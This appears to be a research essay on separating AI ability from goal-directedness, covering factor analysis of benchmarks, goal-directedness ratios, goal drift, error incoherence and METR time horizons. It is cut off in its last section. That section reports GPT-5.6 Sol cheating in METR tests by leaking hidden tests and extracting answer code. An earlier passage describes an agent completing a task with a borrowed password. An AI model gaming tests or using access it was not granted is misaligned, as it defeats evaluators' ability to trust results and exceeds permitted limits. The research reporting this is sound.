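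Van der Maas and colleagues report three objections to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should draw on few abilities. Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, although the theory predicts general ones. These objections rest on facts about people, and it is unclear whether they apply to language models. For these models, overlap plausibly comes from the training data, since developers use much the same internet text. Krakauer notes that this could produce correlations without any shared mechanism.

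Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which abilities help each other grow. Better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child to develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. They compare the mind to a lake. If the water quality, the plants and the fish are all better in some lakes than in others, an ecologist would look for ways in which each supports the rest before looking for a single "lake factor". The model comes from the mathematics of interacting species:

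$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

x_i is the level of ability i, a_i is its growth rate, and K_i is the limit it would reach on its own. M_ij is how much ability j contributes to the growth of ability i. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its limit, and the second adds the growth due to all the other abilities.

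A simulation modelled 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the limits on those abilities were unrelated and the abilities did not help each other, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When the limits correlated 0.5, as they would with a common cause, the abilities also correlated about 0.5 and one factor fitted the data. The result was the same when the limits were unrelated but each ability helped every other (every M_ij was 0.05).

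The algebra shows why. Once growth stops, each ability in the last simulation settles at

$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\sum_j K_j}{1.05}$$

where the sum runs over all 16 limits. Every ability a person has includes the same term, 0.2ΣK_j, and the analysis picks this up as a general factor. But the term is only a total. One person may have a high total because of an exceptional memory and another because of exceptional language skills, and a third may simply have no weak spots.

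The result still held when the researchers made some of the links negative. When they made the links strong within four groups of abilities and weak between them, the analysis found four correlated factors with a general factor above them, which is the usual pattern in human intelligence tests.

Score correlations alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct. The one-factor model with equal loadings and the mutual-help model with equal links imply the same correlations with the same number of parameters, so more data of this kind would not distinguish them. Some mutual-help models, such as one in which abilities help each other in a ring, have no equivalent factor model. Correlations can therefore rule out particular versions of each explanation, but a good fit for a one-factor model does not establish a single cause.

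### Deep and contingent worlds

For AI models, the common cause of correlated scores may lie outside the models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only make a model better at everything at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes completely different work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers work on all of these abilities.

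The history of AI has examples of both narrow and broad capability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text and then beat specialised systems at a range of language tasks.

Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a smaller second component of its data, which seems to follow one developer's priorities. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data to be stronger evidence. That spending isn't conclusive, because skills that models learn from such data may also generalise widely.

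In a contingent world, a correlation between g and goal-directedness (d), like the 0.6 in the invented example, would last only as long as laboratories kept funding work on both. In a deep world, it might be more durable if goal-directedness depends on the one underlying ability. The definition of a deep world doesn't guarantee that it does, because a model could get better at every task it attempts and still be no more likely to finish what it starts.

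### The case for a common cause

The best statistical case for a common cause comes from Krakauer's attempts to remove the effect of time. Later models are better at nearly everything, which alone would make scores correlate. For 19 models with complete results on five static benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the first component still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. The component also appeared among models from the same period, accounting for 92% of the variance in seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% in seven from April to September 2024. Parallel analysis retained it each time.

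General progress over time therefore doesn't explain the whole factor, although groups of seven models are very small. The result is still fully compatible with the contingent world, because within any six months some laboratories have more money, data and computing power than others and can use them to improve every ability at once. Adjusting for release date doesn't remove those differences.

Krakauer also looked at what remained of the test scores after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between these remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that abilities trade off against each other beneath the general factor. The average is not evidence of such trade-offs, because when a component weights five tests almost equally, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, which alone forces an average correlation near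 −0.25. Particular pairs may still be informative, such as the mathematics and science tests, whose remainders correlate at +0.59.

Evidence of transfer supports a common cause more strongly than any of these correlations do. Training on web text improved performance on many tasks that nobody had trained for separately, as we would expect if the tasks shared a common cause. Mutual reinforcement and overlapping abilities could also produce some transfer, but a purely contingent world could not. It is less clear how far this still holds now that developers train on so many tasks directly. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that no developer has trained for, follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a given model.

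A laboratory could learn more from experiments than from shared variance alone. It could train copies of a model on one narrow skill and see which other scores change. It could also train some copies to finish long jobs and compare their science scores with those of copies that didn't get this training. If the trained copies finished more long jobs but their science scores stayed the same, the laboratory would have changed goal-directedness without changing what the static tests measure.

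## Measuring goal-directedness separately from ability

Everitt and colleagues turn their definition of goal-directedness, how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal, into a ratio of returns. A return is a model's average score on a task:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

R_random is the return from choosing actions at random. R_full is the return the researchers would expect if the model fully used its relevant abilities. A goal-directedness (GD) of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A negative value means it does worse than chance, and a value above 1 means the researchers underestimated what it can do.

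Suppose that random actions score 0 on some task. Model A is able to score 0.90 but scores only 0.54, so its goal-directedness is 0.54/0.90 = 0.60. Model B is able to score only 0.60 and scores 0.57, so its goal-directedness is 0.95. B is less able but more goal-directed. The two models would look similar on a leaderboard, although they fall short for different reasons. If A used its abilities as fully as B does, it would score about 0.86, while B could gain at most 0.03 without new skills.

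The result also depends on the random baseline. If random actions earned 0.30 on the same task, A's goal-directedness would fall to 0.40 and B's to 0.90, because each model could earn part of its score without any ability.

### Estimating what a model could have done

Nobody can observe R_full directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it. They break a task into subtasks, test the model on each one alone, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask as well as it did alone.

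Their tasks use a text-based world of toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The researchers test the relevant subtask, measuring, separately. They ask each model to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its errors.

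The simulation takes the true block heights from a real run and adds a randomly drawn error from the model's recorded errors to each. It then picks the two blocks that are tallest with these errors included and records the true height of the tower they would make. R_full is the average of this height over 10,000 repetitions, and R_random is the average for randomly chosen pairs.

In an invented example, the blocks are 9.0, 8.4 and 6.5 cm high. The best tower is 17.4 cm and a random pair averages 15.9 cm. If the simulation draws errors of −0.5, +0.2 and +0.1 cm, the first two blocks still look tallest and the tower is 17.4 cm. With errors of −0.3, −1.2 and +0.9 cm, the third block looks taller than the second, and the tower is only 15.5 cm. If a model measures carefully when that is its only task, the simulation will rarely produce this mistake, so the model's R_full might be 17.2 cm. If its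 real towers average 16.7 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.7 − 15.9)/(17.2 − 15.9), or about 0.6.

The other three tasks work in the same way with more subtasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements | Measuring |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
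| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The above, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In the tasks that involve building two towers, 20% of the model's actions go wrong at random, and 20% of the replies include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 3, 4 and 5 blocks and 30 random seeds (starting conditions) for each task.

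### What the block experiments found

Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The instructions set no limit on measurements, but in one run of the larger task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

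Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. On the two tasks that involved measuring, their scores were close enough to 1 that the shortfall could be due to chance.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on two simpler tests of persistence: how far a model went in rebuilding a 15-block tower after it fell, and how many measurements it took before it chose to stop. There were exceptions, mostly among the Gemini models. We would expect a stable ranking if goal-directedness were a trait of the model. A researcher could in principle fit a factor to such scores, as others do with benchmark scores, but eight models in one environment are too few for that.

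Goal-directedness was only weakly related to task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high goal-directedness on it because they built towers about as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built given arrangements almost perfectly but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

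With eight models, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a weak trend does not show that goal-directedness and ability are unrelated. But the claim about meaning doesn't require them to be unrelated.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Both effects were largest with five blocks, and even the encouraged model performed well below what its abilities should have allowed.

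### Is the shortfall a missing ability?

A critic could accept these results and still deny that they concern goal-directedness. Besides measuring and stacking, a model building a good tower has to work out which steps the task needs, keep track of them, and judge when a measurement is good enough for the next step. The subtasks don't test these other skills, so if a model is bad at combining steps, R_full is too high, and the ratio counts a missing skill as a lack of goal-directedness. For example, if model A's true limit were 0.60 instead of 0.90, its goal-directedness would be 0.90 instead of 0.60.

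Everitt and colleagues reply that the models nearly always had the right approach. In their logs, the models planned to measure the blocks first and then compare arrangements, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also checked whether long conversations caused the poor performance. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation and then asked for the tower or towers. The models generally did better this way than on the composite task, though Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did worse.

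This check makes it unlikely that conversation length is the whole explanation, but it doesn't answer the critic. Researchers who lead a model through the steps are doing the organising for it, so a model that is bad at organising would improve just as much as one that can organise but doesn't. The run with one measurement per block is better evidence against the critic, because Gemini 1.5 Pro identified the better course and didn't take it. The effect of encouragement also counts against the critic, since encouragement should do little for a model that lacks the skill. But the effect was modest, so a missing skill may well explain part of the shortfall.

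The method can also overestimate goal-directedness, because it assumes that short subtasks demand less of it than long tasks do. A model that is careless on the subtasks too will look less able than it is, and its ratio will be too high. If carelessness lowered A's estimated limit from 0.90 to 0.60, A would get an inflated score of 0.90. The researchers also excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened mostly with the smaller models, but a measure of persistence should probably count some of those runs.

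### Limits of the method

All eight models date from early 2025 or before, which is old for this field. None was a reasoning model, one trained to think at length before answering. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. They would like to see the method applied to hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. The method works only for tasks that break down into parts. To apply it to the database migration, an evaluator would need separate tests of copying records, checking them and repairing errors.

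The experiments also cover only goals that the researchers put in the prompt. Developers may train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model that measures each block once may be pursuing those goals very well. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) instead studies which goals models choose for themselves. It adapts an experiment from cognitive science and finds that models choose differently from people. Even Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in experiments, reproduced their choices poorly.

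The ratio also doesn't detect a model that goes too far. The agent that finishes the migration with a borrowed password gets the full return, so its goal-directedness is 1 if its abilities allowed nothing better. *Just Do It!?* (2025) calls this kind of excess "blind goal-directedness" and looks for it in agents that operate computers. Another language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the agent showed an undesired intention of this kind and whether it fully carried that intention out. An agent that attempts something harmful but fails for lack of skill still counts as having shown the intention, which keeps the tendency separate from the skill.

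### Definitions based on explaining behaviour

Earlier definitions start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when this helps us predict what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a probability. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is an agent pursuing some goal with occasional mistakes, or that it is a device following simple rules of reaction. If both are equally likely at the start, then

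$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour on the agent explanation, averaged over possible goals and error rates, and M_d is its probability on the device explanation, averaged over possible rules.

They tried this on objects moving through a grid with four balloons. An object that ran in circles was almost certainly a device, and one that went straight to a balloon was almost certainly an agent. A third took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the odds were still about 98,000 to 1 that it was an agent, because simple rules explained its route even less well than a goal did. An object can therefore be quite inefficient and still count as an agent. But every wrong step lowers M_g, so a sufficiently incompetent agent looks the same as an object moving at random, which the method gave only an 8% chance of being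 an agent.

Whether an object counts as an agent also depends on which kinds of agent the researcher allows for. One object headed for a balloon and then turned towards a different balloon. It counted as an agent when the researchers allowed for agents that change goals, but otherwise the device explanation fitted better.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a goal instead of guessing at random:

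$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual behaviour and U is a possible goal, written as a utility function. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, each with n_D options, and Pa_D is the information available at that decision. For each level of competence, the set Π_U contains a model of how a system pursuing U would behave, and each model is as random as that level permits. The measure uses the model that best predicts the system's behaviour.

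The paper's example is a mouse that has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts 80%, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because both are perfectly predictable from the goal.

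Two mice can both move towards the cheese 80% of the time for different reasons. One has a poor nose that is right 80% of the time, and always follows it. The other has a perfect nose but goes the wrong way 20% of the time. Both have a MEG of 0.19. If finding the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, both average 0.6, compared with 0 for random movement. Everitt and colleagues' ratio is 1 for the first mouse, which could not have done better with its poor nose, and 0.6 for the second, which could have averaged 1.

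So MEG partly measures ability, at least when used in this way. A researcher who knows about the poor nose can avoid the problem by treating the unreliable smell, rather than the cheese's true position, as the information available to the mouse, which raises the first mouse's MEG to 0.69. But this requires the same knowledge of the mouse's abilities that the subtasks are meant to provide.

MEG scores from different tasks are also hard to compare. When MacDermott and colleagues made a goal in a grid world easier to reach, the score of an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) fell, since success on an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. They warn that computing a language model's MEG with respect to its own text would not be very informative, because with enough freedom in choosing the goal, one can find a goal that fits any fixed behaviour perfectly.

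The measure proposed in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) depends even more on ability. It is the probability of getting a policy by picking a random reward and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. A system that pursues its goal persistently but badly will tend to score low, because near-optimal policies are the standard.

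Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate such ratios in toy problems with ten states. They also fine-tuned two versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B, one with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and the other with feedback on a single token in each sequence. A classifier trained to distinguish the two versions on one mathematics dataset could also distinguish them on another. This shows that the type of feedback leaves a detectable trace in the model, but not that the trace is related to pursuing a goal.

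Everitt and colleagues criticise all three approaches for failing to separate goal-directedness from ability. The criticism seems right, though whether it applies to MEG depends on how the researcher models the system. But the three approaches don't need a task that breaks into parts, and they can be used when nobody knows the system's goal. They are also better suited to deciding whether a system is worth describing in terms of goals at all.

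*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* first gives an agent in a grid world ordinary capability tests, because consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. It then changes the environment in controlled ways and examines both the model's behaviour and its internal representations.

### Goal drift

A model may use its abilities fully at the start of a job and lose track of the goal later. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift and measure it in a simulated investment firm. An agent was instructed to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that favoured a rival goal, such as profit, but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of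 its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Because each agent is compared with its own unpressured run, being poor at using the trading tools doesn't by itself raise its score.

All four models drifted to some degree, and the more capable ones did not always drift less. When the goal was profit and the instructions only stated it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ended with drift scores above 0.9, while the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended between 0.5 and 0.6. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal greatly reduced drift in all four.

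In another experiment, the agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of earlier activity, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

A high drift score doesn't always mean weak persistence. Arike and colleagues found that their messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train into models. An agent that gives up profit to cut emissions may therefore be holding on to a goal from its training.

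To look for causes of the drift, the researchers filled the agents' history with meaningless text as long as their real activity. This caused much less drift than the real activity did, so distance from the original instructions is probably not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, the agents failed to return to the task more often as these examples accumulated. This suggests that agents drift because they imitate their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

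Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With clear instructions, all of them held to the goal almost perfectly through 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had the models continue from the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, which began with 32 steps of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

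Models that looked the same on the first test therefore differed widely on the second. This supports the view that a success score can hide differences in how firmly a model keeps to a goal. Menon and colleagues didn't match the models on ability, however, so the result doesn't prove that equally able models differ in this way.

Ability also affects these scores. In the harder version, most models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget and the same models had recovered fully in other settings. But their score is essentially the share of money in the wrong stocks, and they have no run without pressure for comparison, so the score can't distinguish a model that has lost its goal from one that manages a portfolio badly.

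Some of the apparent drift was also due to misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only after the researchers stated explicitly that existing holdings were part of the budget. A smaller set of experiments in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Drift experiments need a rival goal for the model to drift towards. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study failures more generally. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. On the "hot mess" hypothesis, more intelligent systems tend to behave less as though they had a single goal. The researchers ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

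$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Incoherence is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and close to 1 for a model whose errors are entirely inconsistent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led models to reason for longer or take more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

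Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, networks of different sizes learned to imitate a procedure that minimises a function step by step. The larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, so a larger share of their remaining error came from variance.

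Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The results on model size are weak support for this, because incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise just because a model improves. In the software tests, each attempt either passes or fails a given check, and for a single check incoherence equals the pass rate. If a model passes a check in 3 of 10 attempts, its error is 0.70, with 0.49 from bias and 0.21 from variance, so its incoherence is 0.30. If a better model passes in 7 of 10, its error is 0.30, with 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance, so its incoherence is 0.70.

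The multiple-choice tests use a different formula, but a model that goes from consistently wrong to sometimes right also scores as more incoherent on them. This could account for some of the rise in incoherence on hard questions. It doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts, which were about equally accurate, so the finding about length is stronger than the one about difficulty.

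These errors may also have little to do with goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question probably has a misconception, not a hidden aim. Conversely, an agent set on finishing the migration whatever the consequences could get past the old database's restrictions in a different way each time, so its actions would vary widely while its aim stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues mostly chose tasks with clear right answers because bias can't be defined without a right answer. They add that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, consistent error could come to make up most of the model's error as it improves.

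Inconsistency matters more in long tasks because variance tends to accumulate unless something corrects it. Averaging several answers to the same exam question reduced variance in the experiments, but an agent that has deleted a database table usually can't average over other attempts. To finish long tasks reliably, an agent has to notice and correct its own mistakes, and some people regard this self-correction as evidence of goal pursuit in itself.

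## Long tasks and autonomous action

An exam question is over once the model has answered it. In a week-long database migration, each action changes what the agent has to deal with next. If it mislabels a column on Monday, it will copy the wrong data on Tuesday. It has to keep track of which tables it has finished, change its plan when the new database rejects a date format, and find and repair its own mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills that single steps require. (METR is a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.)

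### How errors compound

In the simplest model of a long task, the agent succeeds at each step with the same probability p, whatever happened before. It can't repair anything, so one error ruins the job. The probability of completing n steps, and the number of steps H_s that the agent completes with probability s, are

$$P(n) = p^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
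|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

The two agents' success rates differ by 0.9 percentage points per step, but the stronger agent can manage tasks ten times as long. On a static benchmark of 200 questions as hard as these steps, the weaker agent would get about two wrong and the stronger usually none. A few mistakes in the answer key would hide the difference. Static scores can therefore level off near the maximum while the length of the tasks agents can complete is still growing fast.

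The formula has no term for goal-directedness. If a developer raises a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, the model can complete jobs ten times as long, even if its persistence hasn't changed. So success on longer tasks isn't by itself evidence that a model has become more goal-directed.

But greater persistence can also increase the length of task an agent can complete. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right but has a 0.9% chance at each step of declaring the job finished too early. Its chance of getting through a step is 0.999 × 0.991, or 99.0%, so it has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. An agent that never stops early but makes ten times as many errors has the same chance. Training the first agent not to stop early would let it complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, with no gain in skill.

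Fixing errors matters just as much as avoiding them. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Fixing an error takes skill, but the agent also has to check its work, and whether it does is partly a matter of propensity.

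### Accuracy that falls during a run

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy per step stays constant in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model only had to keep repeating this simple step, which required no planning or outside knowledge.

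All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, whereas a constant 99% accuracy per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns dropped as the run went on, so the assumption of constant accuracy was too optimistic.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further when they put errors into the history, and the drop grew with the number of errors. Very large models had almost no trouble with length alone, but they still made more mistakes after seeing their own mistakes. The goal drift experiments described earlier similarly suggested that agents tend to imitate their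 own past behaviour.

Qwen3 models that think before answering didn't have this problem, even when every answer in their history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the preceding text, or the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier thinking is no longer in their context.

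The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each addition were an independent step, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would account for an eighteenfold difference in the number of additions.

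These results support the claim that tasks can get longer without any change in goals, because every model had the same instruction and larger models followed it for longer. The task is very artificial, though. Nothing unexpected happens, there is only one correct plan, and the scoring treats any error as final, even if the model later corrects it. In principle, a model could also do the single-turn additions in parallel, so they may not be separate steps.

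### How METR fits a time horizon

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps, so METR measures their length in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then gives each model a scaffold, runs it six times on every task and fits the curve

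$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem.

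The horizons have grown so quickly that the test suite can no longer measure the longest ones reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

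METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

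The new suite has longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from real work are also much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These rates would correspond to a 50% time horizon of around three hours or less, compared with about 40 hours on METR's new suite.

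*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* treats such gaps as evidence that METR's charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The comparison is rough because the two organisations estimate human time differently and OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over. But measurement alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its original time-horizon study found that agents struggle when they lack clear feedback or have to find information themselves.

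### Half-lives and mixed tasks

If the simple step model held for METR's tasks, success would fall exponentially with their length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this and gave each agent a half-life h:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

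Other models fit less well. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts 80% horizons at four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the half-life model predicts about three times. Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The risk of failure stays constant during a task if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found a k of around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk was probably not constant. He also noted that newer models had improved mainly through changes in λ, which reduce the risk at every length, while k had hardly changed.

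A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's risk of failure seem to fall as it works, even when the risk is constant within every task. An apparent fall therefore does not by itself show that agents become more reliable as they settle into a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour for some agent, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, its success rate would fall to 28% at four hours and 8% at eight. With the mixture, the rates are 45% and 36%, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group.

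Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk of failure within each task. Testing more tasks of the same kind wouldn't show which is correct, but running one task repeatedly can help. If the risk is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If both runs succeed more often than that, the risk rises within tasks.

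Zhao finds evidence of this for five frontier models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task is just more of the same work as a short one, which METR's data can't confirm. Repeated runs could also agree because human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI.

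METR's description of GPT-5 suggests that the model's success depends heavily on the task. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. A 50% horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks a model can do at all. It can't show whether a model fails on long tasks because it makes mistakes, gives up or lacks a particular skill.

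### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, a model's behaviour directly affected the measurement of its time horizon. While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

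METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it left them out or accepted them as successes:

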